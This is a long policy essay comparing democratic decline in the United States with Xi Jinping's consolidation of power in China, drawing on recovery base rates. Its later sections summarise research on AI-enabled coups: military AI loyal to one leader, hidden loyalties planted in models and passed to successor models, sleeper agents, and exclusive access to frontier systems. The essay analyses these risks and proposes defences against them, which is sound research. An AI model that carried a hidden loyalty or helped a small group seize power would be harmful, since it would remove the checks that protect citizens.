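Most of the industry has been more accommodating. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, largely to support Trump. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google sat near the front at Trump's inauguration in January 2025, and their companies each gave $1 million towards it. Two weeks later Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. It had made the promise in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political fund in 2025.

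Companies that do not volunteer their support can come under pressure. In August 2025 Trump called for the chief executive of the chipmaker Intel to resign. About two weeks later Intel agreed to let the government take a stake of roughly 10%, and the chief executive kept his job. This resembles the pressure on CBS's owner, and it weakens the claim that private ownership keeps AI out of a president's hands. A president who wanted AI for an unlawful purpose would need only one capable company to agree.

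Yet wealthy allies can also desert a president. Musk quarrelled publicly with Trump in June 2025, threatened to withdraw the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, and backed down within hours. He later returned to the Republican side and gave $158 million to a fund that supported Paxton in Texas, according to Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*. Paxton lost the race. Companies that courted the president for practical reasons now have similar reasons to get along with the Democrats who will run Congress. Because these companies side with whoever holds power, they are poor defenders of democracy, but they are also unreliable partners for a president whose term is ending.

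### How Xi removed the limits on his rule

Senior Chinese officials could once remove their leader. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, other leaders arrested his closest allies, and within a few years they had pushed aside his chosen successor. Party elders forced out one general secretary, the head of the party, in 1987 and another in 1989. To prevent another leader from ruling as Mao had, China limited the president to two consecutive terms in its 1982 constitution, and the party gradually adopted informal rules on retirement. Jiang Zemin gave up the top party post in 2002 after 13 years, and Hu Jintao did so in 2012 after 10.

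In March 2018 China's legislature, the National People's Congress, voted 2,958 to 2 to abolish the presidential term limit. The presidency is the least powerful of Xi's three main posts, and there was never a formal limit on the other two, head of the party and head of its military commission. The change mattered because it showed that he did not intend to follow the custom. He began a third term as party leader in October 2022, with allies in every other seat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the party. None of them was an obvious successor.

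### The purges of 2023 to 2026

Xi has since removed many of the people he promoted. The Central Committee, which formally elects the party leader, began its current term in 2022 with 376 full and alternate members. Only 279 attended its meeting in late October 2026, the lowest attendance rate since Mao's time, according to The Straits Times' *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences*. The meeting confirmed the expulsion of 33 officials from the party. Chen Gang, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, estimates that about a fifth of the full members have now been expelled (The Straits Times' *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress*). Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri* cites BBC figures of 51 removals in Xi's third term, 35 in his first and five in his second.

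The army lost the most. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, which answer to the party rather than to the state. The commission had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi himself and Zhang Shengmin, a general whose career was in discipline rather than command. Investigators detained its senior vice chairman, Zhang Youxia, in January 2026, and the party expelled him in September. Many observers had considered Zhang Youxia, whose father fought alongside Xi's, to be Xi's closest ally in uniform. State media accused him and another general, Liu Zhenli, of corruption involving "exceptionally large sums of money" (CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026)). The army's newspaper claimed that the expulsions had removed a political danger (PTI's *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026)),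 which suggests that loyalty was at issue as well as money. By February, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had counted more than 100 senior officers removed since 2022, according to The Rio Times' *China’s Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (2026).

The party has expelled civilian officials too. Business Today's *China's Communist Party expels 33 senior officials* lists a former industry minister, a former head of the securities regulator and Liu Jianchao, a diplomat once regarded as a possible foreign minister.

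Analysts disagree about what the purges mean. Ruby Osman of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, sees them more as an attempt to build a disciplined system that can outlast one leader than as an attack on rivals. Chong Ja Ian of Carnegie China thinks the campaign now serves to consolidate authority and will continue for as long as Xi feels insecure. Chen Pokong, a commentator in the United States, sees the vacancies as signs of unresolved power struggles and weakening control over the army. ANI's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* reports Chen's view from *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper long hostile to the party.

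Corruption in the Chinese army is real, and the secrecy around the arrests makes any motive for them hard to prove. But in Svolik's terms, the outcome matters more than the motive. If Xi had strong rivals, the arrest of the most senior general would have been the time for them to act, and nobody visibly did. The men who could most easily have organised a coup are in prison or watched by a discipline officer. Xi may well be insecure, as Chen Pokong suggests, but still too strong for anyone to remove.

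### Companies and their founders in China

Chinese companies have even less room to refuse. The party requires a party organisation in any firm with at least three party members, and according to official figures, 73% of private firms had one in 2017. Many of these organisations do little beyond holding study sessions, but they give the party a presence inside the firm. The state also takes small stakes with special rights, known as golden shares. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work.

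Jack Ma of Alibaba, the best-known founder to test these limits, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Days later they halted the stock market listing of his payments company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months, regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion in 2021, and he gave up control of Ant in 2023. The ride-hailing company Didi faced an investigation days after it listed its shares in New York in 2021. The founders of ByteDance and the online retailer Pinduoduo gave up their top posts that year.

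Xi has since repaired relations with the industry, and in February 2025 he met Ma, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and other entrepreneurs and promised them support. The state wants successful AI companies and has learned that frightening their founders does economic damage, which gives the founders some influence over taxes, subsidies and regulation. But Ma lost control of a company for criticising regulators in one speech, and no Chinese AI company has openly refused the army and then beaten the government in court, as Anthropic did in California.

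### Does Xi still face elite competition?

The 21st Party Congress will meet in Beijing in the second half of 2027, and analysts widely expect Xi to win a fourth term as party leader. At the last congress, about 2,300 delegates chose the Central Committee from a list with roughly 8% more names than seats. The new committee then approved a single list for the Politburo and a single candidate for general secretary. The candidates had been chosen in the preceding months through a process that Xi controlled.

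Chinese officials still compete for promotion, and ministries and provinces fight over money. Local officials can frustrate Beijing by doing as little as possible, and Anthony Saich of Harvard describes Xi as still frustrated with them. Public pressure occasionally affects policy too. In late 2022, after protests in several cities and with the virus already spreading, the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy within weeks.

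None of this is the kind of elite competition that lets officials refuse or replace a leader. Officials compete for Xi's favour, which strengthens him, and they can delay his instructions but cannot openly reject them. By the tests that Geddes, Wright and Frantz use, China has moved far from party rule and towards personalist rule, because Xi decides who sits on the top committees and has purged the army's command. The party is still a large organisation with its own rules and could outlast him. For now, though, Chinese AI leadership would mean leadership by Xi more than by a party whose members can correct him.

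Change is most likely when Xi dies or becomes seriously ill. He will be 74 at the 2027 party congress and would be 79 at the end of a fourth term. After Stalin died in 1953 and Mao in 1976, the remaining leaders competed fiercely for power, arrested the most feared among them and reversed some of the dead leader's harshest policies within a few years. Something similar could happen after Xi, but the remaining leaders would be people he chose for their loyalty, and nothing requires them to share power with anyone outside the party.

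## How often do countries recover from democratic decline or leave one-party rule?

The next chance for the United States to change direction is the presidential election of November 2028. China's most likely chance is Xi's death or illness, which could come at any time. Base rates, meaning how often similar events have changed other countries, can help estimate how likely either is to bring change.

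### How many declines reverse

V-Dem uses the term U-turn for the restoration of democracy soon after a period of backsliding. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, searched for U-turns in every country since 1900, using V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index. They date the start of a decline to a loss of at least 0.01 in a year, and count the decline if losses reach 0.10 in total. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or 0.10 over five, or when it barely moves for five years. The decline and a later rise of at least 0.10 count as one U-turn if the rise starts within five years of the decline's last year. Nord and colleagues admit that the five-year limit is arbitrary, but it gives most countries time to hold an election.

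In the final count in Nord (2025), 102 of 198 democratic declines between 1900 and 2023 reversed, or 52%. The share was 73% over the last thirty years. Of all the recoveries, 90% returned the country to roughly its old level of democracy or above it. The 2024 version of the paper suggests that recoveries were less common during the Cold War because foreign powers propped up friendly dictators, which made a takeover easier to sustain.

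These rates cover only declines that have ended. Forty more were still under way at the end of 2022, and a decline that lasts for decades is not counted as a failure until it ends. If none of the forty recovered, the 2024 version's recovery rate since the mid-1990s would fall from 70% to 37%. Nord and colleagues therefore overstate the finding in their 2026 report when they write that roughly 70% of all recent episodes "have been reversed".

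Some of the recoveries also have little to do with elected leaders who weaken democracy. Several in Europe consist of Nazi occupation followed by liberation. Argentina accounts for five between 1930 and 1974, most of them military coups followed by new elections. The army took power again two years after the fifth.

Democracies that began to decline are a closer match for the United States. *U-turns* (2025), a V-Dem policy brief by Nord and Staffan Lindberg, covers 49 such declines that had begun since 1994 and whose outcome was known. In 41 of them the country became an autocracy, but about half of those 41 soon returned to democracy. Including the eight cases in which democracy never broke down, roughly six in ten ended in democracy. In successful recoveries, the decline stopped about four years after it began and reversed after about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country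 had regained its earlier level of democracy after a decline of more than ten years.

### How many recoveries last

In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025) studied countries that had gone from democracy to authoritarian rule and back since 1994. Nearly 90% of them failed to maintain their regained level of democracy for five years. They attribute this to the lasting damage that authoritarian governments do, growing international tolerance of authoritarian rule, and the temptation for new leaders to keep the powers they inherit.

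Other counts fall between these extremes. *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* finds 27 instances of elected leaders eroding democracy since 1999. In 20 of them, the leader left office before completing the change to authoritarian rule, usually after an election, and 15 of the 20 successors halted or reversed the damage. *Alarm or Caution?* (Somer and McCoy, 2026) finds that only four of the 25 countries that have backslid since 1990 reversed the decline.

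| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2025 version | Declines in the last 30 years | A recovery starts within five years | 73% |
| V-Dem policy brief | Declines that began in democracies since 1994 | The country stays or soon becomes a democracy again | about 60% |
| *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* | 27 instances since 1999 | A successor halts or reverses the erosion | 56% |
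| Somer and McCoy | 25 countries since 1990 | The country reverses the decline | 16% |
| Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr | Countries that lost and regained democracy since 1994 | The recovery holds for five years | about 10% |

*Can America recover from Trump?* (2025), a Vox article, describes the findings of the V-Dem team and of Bianchi and her co-authors as seemingly opposite. Both can be true, because voters often remove leaders who weaken democracy, but their countries often stay unstable. The lower recovery figures matter more for deciding who should hold frontier compute, because the technology will outlast several governments and the higher figures only measure how often a dangerous leader loses power.

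Events since 2023 support a pessimistic view of democratic recovery. That year V-Dem researchers identified eight recent recoveries, which Democracy Digest's *International support can fuel democratic resurgence* lists as Bolivia, Ecuador, the Maldives, Moldova, North Macedonia, Slovenia, South Korea and Zambia. By the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues counted Slovenia and Moldova among the 44 countries in decline, with Ecuador close to joining them. Zambia was an autocracy again, and the Maldives had begun to slip. South Korea had survived its president's attempt to impose martial law in December 2024. Of the eight, only Bolivia and Zambia were still on the list of ten recovering countries, and Zambia qualified only on a technicality. Two others on that list, Thailand and Benin, had improved without becoming democracies.

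### Four governments that voters removed

Poland's Law and Justice party came to power in 2015, filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyalists and took control of public television. In October 2023 it won the most votes but lost its majority, and Donald Tusk formed a broad coalition government that December. Poland's Liberal Democracy Index has since risen by 0.23, the second-largest gain among current recoveries, but it remains below its 2015 level. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, blocked bills to repair the courts. Karol Nawrocki, whom the party also backed, won the presidency in June 2025, and Tusk lacks the three-fifths majority he needs to override vetoes. More than two thousand judges were appointed through a council that the old government had politicised, and dismissing them all would look like another purge.

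An American government elected in 2028 would face part of this problem. A new president could cancel Trump's executive orders in a day, but federal judges serve for life, and a precedent such as *Slaughter* would still stand.

Brazilian voters removed their leader sooner, after one term. Jair Bolsonaro attacked the press and the electoral system, and in October 2022 he lost by less than two percentage points to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who had the support of nine parties. The commanders of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to join a plan to keep Bolsonaro in office. Electoral judges barred him from running until 2030, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for attempting a coup. Brazil's score has risen by 0.16.

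American institutions also withstood an attempt to overturn an election, in 2021, but unlike in Brazil, no court or legislature barred the man responsible from office, and he returned to the presidency. Brazil's success still depended on a very narrow election margin, and Nord and colleagues described the country as deeply polarised and its 2026 election as decisive.

Hungary is the hardest test of the ten-year pattern. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, took power in 2010, and V-Dem has classed the country as an autocracy since 2018. On 12 April 2026, Tisza, a party led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament with a little over half of the vote, helped by an election law Orbán had written that magnified the largest party's majority. Orbán conceded that night.

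Magyar became prime minister in May. He had called on the president and other senior Orbán appointees to resign and promised to limit prime ministers to two terms. His majority can amend the constitution without other parties, so he doesn't face Tusk's problem with vetoes. But Orbán also began with such a majority, and Hungary's recovery now depends on Magyar giving up powers that Orbán used. To return to its 2009 level, Hungary would have to gain about 0.45 on the Liberal Democracy Index. The largest gain in any current recovery is 0.29, in Mauritius.

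Voting out a repressive government does not guarantee that its successor will protect democracy. In Zambia, the same president led a democratic recovery and then its reversal. Hakainde Hichilema spent four months in jail on a treason charge in 2017 under President Edgar Lungu, whom he beat decisively in 2021. His government repealed the law against defaming the president, and by 2022 V-Dem again classed Zambia as a democracy. Then journalists and critics came under renewed pressure, and new cyber laws in 2025 widened the state's power to intercept communications. V-Dem reclassified the country as an autocracy that year, though its score was still 0.07 higher than in 2019.

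### Would the United States recover?

Nord and colleagues name three conditions for an American recovery. Institutions, above all the courts and elections, have to hold back the decline. Society has to drive the recovery through a united opposition, independent media and sustained peaceful protest. Both have to work early, because most recoveries come around the end of the first electoral cycle. Nord and colleagues expect the Supreme Court to be vital and the states to be an important check on federal interference in elections.

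Much of this is in place in the United States. About seven million people joined some 2,700 protest rallies on 18 October 2025, and the opposition won both chambers of Congress a year later. But the *U-turns* brief concludes that legislatures can do very little to stop a decline once it has begun. Removing the leader at the ballot box has worked much better. That will be tested in the United States in 2028, about five years after V-Dem's last pre-decline score, which is still within the period when most recoveries happen.

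The brief, published in January 2025, listed the United States with Brazil and Poland as a democracy that had avoided breakdown. Within a year, the American score had fallen much further than in Trump's first term, so the last American recovery failed by the stricter definition of success.

Few of the countries in these data are rich, and none is as rich as the United States or has held elections for as long. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy with an income above Argentina's in 1975 had ever fallen. American democracy should be very safe by that rule. But Hungary was well above the threshold when it became an autocracy by V-Dem's measure, so wealth doesn't rule out breakdown, though it makes it less likely.

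Long experience of democracy helps too, mostly by preventing a decline from starting. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a democracy's resistance to the onset of decline from its ability to avoid breakdown afterwards. Democracies have resisted onset well since 1900, though less well since the end of the Cold War. The United States is already in decline, so only the odds for countries at that stage apply to it. Some features of the American system improve those odds: a president's term ends on a fixed date, the fifty states run their own elections, and the opposition can hold power in state governments. Federalism doesn't guarantee recovery, though, since India is also a federation.

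Other differences make recovery less likely in the United States. Nord and colleagues note that it is the only country where a movement of this kind has captured one of the two parties in a rigid two-party system. Polish and Brazilian voters could choose among several alternatives, while an American conservative who objects to the president usually has to vote for the Democrats or stay home. American judges also serve longer, and precedents stay in force longer, than in most of the countries studied. The European Union gave Poland and Hungary a further incentive to repair their courts by withholding money until they did, and no outside body has similar influence over the United States.

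Kaufman (2025), a political scientist who studies backsliding, observes that outright collapse is fairly rare, but that tallies of collapse miss a much larger number of episodes that stop short of it. The United States could realistically become a damaged democracy that repeatedly recovers in part and declines again. On balance, its chance of remaining or again becoming a working democracy should be better than the six in ten for all declining democracies, but its chance of regaining its 2015 score and keeping it for a generation is much lower.

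### How one-party regimes end

China's democracy score is too low to fall by 0.10, so China cannot count as a U-turn. The relevant base rate is how often one-party regimes end. The standard data come from Geddes, Wright and Frantz, who catalogued 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. Dominant-party regimes lasted about 26 years on average, compared with about 11 for personalist regimes and 7 for military ones. When an autocracy of any type fell, another autocracy replaced it more than half of the time. Dominant-party regimes gave way to democracy more often than personalist ones did.

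Party regimes last 26 years on average, so roughly 4% end in a given year. If about half of those endings lead to democracy, the chance of a party regime becoming a democracy is around 2% a year, or just under one in five over a decade. This estimate is crude because the risk varies by year and country. Even so, the estimated chances for China and the United States differ widely, because declining democracies have recovered at several times that rate, usually within one or two elections.

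Taiwan shows that a ruling party can give up power. The Kuomintang ended 38 years of martial law in 1987, allowed the first direct presidential election in 1996 and lost the presidency in 2000. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party gave up the presidency the same year, after 71 years in power, but V-Dem now classes Mexico, under a different party, as an autocracy again. The Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991 after 74 years. Russia then opened up briefly, but it now scores only slightly above China.

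### From Mao to Deng to Xi

A country can change a great deal without changing its regime, as China has. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused a famine that killed tens of millions, and his Cultural Revolution set students against teachers and officials from 1966 until his death ten years later. From 1978 Deng Xiaoping and his allies let families farm their own plots, opened the country to foreign investment and cleared the names of many people condemned in Mao's campaigns. By the 2000s most Chinese could choose their jobs and travel abroad. Investigative reporters exposed local scandals, and a small group of lawyers took rights cases to court.

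China's democracy score stayed near zero between 1970 and 2005, yet ordinary people became far freer. Anyone who assumes that Xi's China will stay as it is has to explain why this pattern would stop now. A successor might want to reassure businesses, restore collective leadership and relax censorship, as Deng partly did after Mao. Even a leader as strong as Xi can abandon a failing policy, as the party's quick reversal on zero-Covid showed.

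The same history supports a harsher reading. Mao governed for 27 years, and only his death allowed a lasting change of course. Deng's reforms never gave anyone outside the party the power to block their reversal, and in 1989 he sent the army against protesters who wanted more reform. Xi could therefore undo much of the opening within a few years without breaking any law. China has corrected some enormous mistakes, but only when its leaders chose to. A new leader might use any AI lead more gently than Xi would, but nobody could make him do so. It is also uncertain whether the succession would come before AI systems become decisive.

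### Why China may not follow the average

Several features suggest that the Chinese Communist Party will rule longer than average. It came to power through a revolution, and Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way found in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that revolutionary regimes last much longer than others. They tend to control the army closely and have already destroyed their rivals. The communist governments that fell quickly in Eastern Europe in 1989 had depended on Soviet troops, while China's does not depend on foreign troops. The People's Republic, at 77 years old, has already outlived the Soviet Union. China also has no legal opposition party that could take over after a crisis, as Tisza did in Hungary.

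In theory, economic development should weaken one-party rule. Taiwan and South Korea became democracies as they grew richer, and in 1996 the economist Henry Rowen predicted that China would do the same by about 2015, but it is still far from democratic. Growth created an educated middle class, but it also gave the Communist Party popular support and money for surveillance. Nobody has shown that the middle class will eventually demand elections.

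Xi's purges, which strengthened his personal dominance, may have shortened the party's rule, since personalist regimes don't last as long as party regimes. The purges have also made a democratic ending less likely and a violent one more likely. Because China has nuclear weapons and advanced AI, a violent collapse could endanger people far beyond its borders.

All these rates are based on few countries as large as the United States or China, and on rulers who did not have advanced AI. The fall of the Soviet Union, the only other communist superpower, surprised most of the people who studied it. That is a reason to give China a somewhat higher chance of sudden change than its 77 years of survival would imply, though Russia's path since 1991 suggests that such a change might not lead to democracy.

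## Could advanced AI make a loss of democracy permanent?

Every rate of democratic recovery comes from countries whose rulers depended on other people. Bolsonaro needed military commanders' help to stay in office, and they refused. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and ordinary workers, a ruler would no longer need those people's consent, and the historical rates might be of little use for predicting whether democracy would recover.

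An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that uses AI to do what once needed many people's cooperation. The fullest account of how one might happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper considers systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No existing system can do all of this, but the paper notes that many researchers and industry leaders consider such systems plausible within five or ten years. It estimates that a company could then afford to run millions or even billions of copies at once.

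Even if AI concentrates power, the loss of democracy may not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that an account of permanent disempowerment has to explain why the available means of correction fail. In a democracy those means include courts, elections, strikes and soldiers who disobey, while in a dictatorship they are mainly rivals inside the regime and the ruler's death.

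### AI that obeys one leader

Mature democracies rarely suffer military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A plotter would have to win over many of them without any of them reporting him. He would not have to win over military machines, because their designers and commanders decide whose orders they follow.

Forethought gives several reasons why a state might deploy machines too loyal to its leader. A president is commander-in-chief, so he can reasonably argue that military systems should obey him. A war, or fear of one, could also lead the state to deploy the systems before testing them properly. In one scenario, robots replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. Their makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which comes first when the two conflict.

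Instructing AI systems to follow the law would not solve the problem either, because in a constitutional crisis people disagree about what the law is. The Trump administration already promises to obey only "lawful" court rulings, and the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". An AI system with the same instruction would have to choose between a judge's order and the opinion of the president's lawyers. Human officers face that choice too, but thousands of them will not all choose the same way, while thousands of copies of one model probably would.

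Armies buy weapons cautiously, and generals don't want any that might attack the government, but a plotter would not need to automate the whole army. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also secretly serve someone unknown to its users. Researchers have already trained models, known as sleeper agents, that hide their real aim until they have a chance to act on it. Forethought thinks it would be very hard to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model today, because doing so would take many engineers and the deception would be easy to discover.

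That protection would weaken once AI systems do most of the work of building new ones. A company's chief executive could then order obedient AI workers to plant the loyalty in the next model, which would plant it in its successor. Years later the army might buy a system descended from these models, and its testers might miss the loyalty, especially if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

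The United States may be more exposed to this danger than China is. Private companies build America's best models, and the founders hold great power within those companies. The Chinese Communist Party would quickly act against a founder who seemed to be gathering power, as it did against Jack Ma. In China, a model's hidden loyalty would more likely benefit an official or Xi.

Forethought wants independent auditors to examine models, their training data and the code that trained them. Hadshar has since pointed out that these audits could remove a check on the government. A well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to switch off its models if a government used them to seize power, and an audit could expose it.

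### Exclusive access to the best systems

A small group could also gain an advantage through exclusive access to the strongest systems, even if the army had automated nothing. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall as costs rise, and cites an estimate that the largest training run will cost more than a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

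Access within each company may narrow too. Companies use new models internally for months before release, and they have good reasons to keep a model that is very good at hacking, such as Mythos Preview, from the public. But executives and senior officials could demand access that everyone else lacks, and if AI replaced the company's researchers, few people would still know what the newest model could do.

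A group that controlled advanced AI could use it to hack automated weapons or secretly design new ones. It could also get better political and legal advice than its opponents. Restricting access to dangerous models for safety reasons could therefore make a coup easier. As a compromise, Forethought proposes sharing the strongest capabilities with several bodies that can watch one another, including Congress, rather than with the public.

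### Backsliding with better tools

AI could help a president even without robot soldiers. Governments often have legal powers that they use sparingly because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could search every opponent's taxes, permits and contracts for violations. He could also use AI to replace officials who might refuse an order or leak it.

American immigration officials violated hundreds of court orders, partly because they detained more people than their staff could handle. AI could help them meet judges' deadlines, but it could also let them detain many more people. The outcome would depend on what the government wanted.

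Forethought adds that governments with large oil revenues often answer less to their citizens, because they depend less on taxing them. Taxes on a few very profitable AI companies could have a similar effect. Job losses and international tension could also cause the kind of upheaval that makes coups and backsliding more common.

Forethought attaches no probability to these scenarios. Its researchers think countermeasures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work starts now. For example, they want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to make sure no single person can command enough of it to stage a coup. They also want contracts to limit what governments may do with AI, reasoning that a government cannot change a supplier's terms by itself.

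The Pentagon's switch from Anthropic to OpenAI exposed a weakness in that last idea. Congress could make limits firmer by writing them into law, and it could do so before the dangerous systems exist, when a president has less to gain by resisting.

### Elections that continue but stop mattering

Hadshar has also described a slower route that needs no coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she said she feared that small groups could come to make the important decisions regardless of how Americans voted, though she did not expect Americans to lose the right to vote.

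One cause would be economic dependence. Employers and governments have to take some account of what workers want, because people can withhold their labour and nobody can confiscate it. If AI could do nearly all valuable work, most people would lose that influence. Money would also buy power more easily, because an owner could copy AI workers at will, whereas recruiting and managing people is slow.

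The other cause would be a loss of public understanding. Hadshar expects events and information to come so fast that people will need AI to decide what deserves attention. Journalists and judges would need it too, so whoever controlled the AI could influence the people whose job is to check the powerful.

In the America she imagines, party insiders choose candidates using biased AI systems that large technology companies run. Nobody has a job, so voters pick whoever offers the largest state payments, and most are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy, investment and much of what the public believes.

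Hadshar's argument depends heavily on AI replacing most human work. If AI stopped improving, she would expect only the moderate concentration of power that has happened before. Critics can ask why people would allow an outcome that harms nearly everyone. She replies that powerful groups already act strategically, and she does not count on everyone else starting to act sensibly. She also accepts that AI could help large numbers of people organise faster than they can now.

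The 2026 midterms are evidence that the United States is not yet in this position, since voters took both chambers of Congress from the president's party despite its rich backers. But no single event would mark the change, and V-Dem's experts could keep rating elections free and fair for years after those elections had stopped deciding much.

Chinese citizens could also lose influence by this slower route. They cannot vote out their leaders, so their influence comes from the party's need for a working economy and its fear of unrest. Both mattered when the government abandoned zero-Covid. If the party no longer needed most of its workers, it could ignore them more safely.

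### What would have to fail for good

Tyrannies have usually ended because other countries defeated or outperformed them, insiders turned on the ruler, or the ruler died and his successors changed course. The Allies conquered Nazi Germany, for example, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with richer rivals.

AI could weaken several threats to a dictatorship. Forethought argues that a ruler could eventually replace even his closest allies with machines, leaving no insiders to betray him. He could also instruct AI systems to pursue his goals long after his death. Hadshar adds that if one state dominated the world, no rival could defeat or outperform it. Several powers might instead use AI to enforce a division of the world indefinitely, though she is unsure whether that is technically possible.

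A ruler could become entrenched, meaning that nobody inside the country could remove him, even while strong rivals remained abroad. But he would still need reliable machines, chips, power stations and repairs. Until robots could do all the work of providing these, engineers and foreign suppliers would keep some influence over him. The claim that AI could make a dictatorship last much longer is therefore easier to support than the claim that it could make one last forever.

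### How a national lead raises the stakes at home

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the assumptions of advocates of American leadership to argue that a large lead could endanger democracy, which those advocates say it would protect. They suppose, as Aschenbrenner did, that superintelligence would let one country defeat any other army. They argue that the company, project leader or security officials in control of it would then also be stronger than the rest of their own country, which would make a successful coup far more likely.

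A race would increase the danger because the government would develop the system quickly and in secret, leaving the public no say in whose orders the system followed or when it should refuse. Katzke and Futerman agree that American domination would be better than Chinese or Russian domination as long as the United States kept its liberal character, but they argue that winning the race would probably destroy that character. Rendall and colleagues also warn about internal dictators, but they cite Katzke and Futerman without developing the point, so the two papers provide only one argument.

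The argument that advanced AI could make a loss of democracy permanent depends on one group gaining a decisive lead. If AI improves gradually and rivals keep up, no group gains overwhelming power at home or abroad. But advocates of US AI leadership who expect a decisive lead also have to accept the danger it would create at home.

A lead over China does not have to concentrate power inside the United States. Suppose five competing American companies were each 18 months ahead of the best Chinese laboratory. Each company could still expose or resist the others. If the government merged all five into one secret project, it might extend the lead only a little while greatly increasing the danger of concentrated power at home. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme in 2024. Export controls do not require such a programme, so the risk of concentrated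 power is a stronger argument against merging the companies than against keeping chips out of China.

Katzke and Futerman think both countries would be better off if neither raced to build advanced AI. In their illustration, each country scores 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. A country therefore benefits from racing only if it expects the other to race, and verified agreements could remove that fear.

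Their scores treat each country as a single actor that wants to preserve its own political system. A president who would gain personal power from winning might not see the end of American democracy as a loss, and Xi has no democracy to lose. The less accountable leaders are, the weaker their incentive for restraint, so backsliding weakens that incentive in the United States.

### AI-assisted repression in Xinjiang

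In China, AI already helps the state control people. Repression in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most Uyghurs live, escalated after Chen Quanguo became the region's party secretary in August 2016. The authorities detained about a million Uyghurs in camps. Some of the camps appear to have closed, but hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison, and mass surveillance continues (Human Rights Watch, *China*, 2026).

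Purchasing records show what the police wanted from technology. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a Washington research group, examined more than 340,000 records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) quotes phrases from them, including "Identification of Non-Han Persons Including an Independent Alarm" and "11 types and 59 kinds of key persons". Some of the equipment came from democracies. A subsidiary of the French company Thales received more than $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for fingerprint and palm-print systems for the Hong Kong police.

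These records do not show how well the technology works, and the camps also needed guards, police and officials. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) makes the more modest claim that AI does not create authoritarian practices but greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. Xinjiang supports that view. The party-state carried out mass detention there with software far weaker than today's because enough people were willing to do the work.

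China is updating its cameras nationwide. Police can find footage by typing a description such as "a woman wearing a red hat", whereas the old system needed a picture to search with, according to Antena 3's *Algoritmul care te vede înainte să te miști*, which summarises a May 2026 *Financial Times* analysis. Political scientist Minxin Pei told the newspaper that the old system is "reactive" and bad at predicting the intentions of people it is not already watching.

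In 2024, after a series of attacks in public places, China's public security minister ordered police to move towards "predictive policing". Spending so far is modest. The first generation of cameras cost about 300 billion yuan, while the dozen new tenders that the *Financial Times* examined had budgets of roughly 1 to 10 million yuan per district (The Insider's *FT*).

Other projects aim more directly at politics. Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet censorship systems, is developing tools that use people's browsing, location and phone records to estimate their "political risk" before they do anything in public, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026). An American lead also does not entirely keep the newest models from Chinese security agencies. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected intelligence operation, aligned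 with the Chinese government, that was misusing Claude, as Human Rights in China later reported.

### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

The best evidence that AI strengthens the Chinese regime comes from an economics paper, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which matched local unrest with police purchases of facial recognition. Its data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

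They first found that unrest led police to buy more, mostly in the following quarter, with only small increases beforehand. Because places with unrest might also have differed in other ways, such as faster economic growth, they repeated the test using only the differences in unrest that local weather could explain. Weather affects whether crowds gather but is unlikely to affect police budgets directly. The result was similar.

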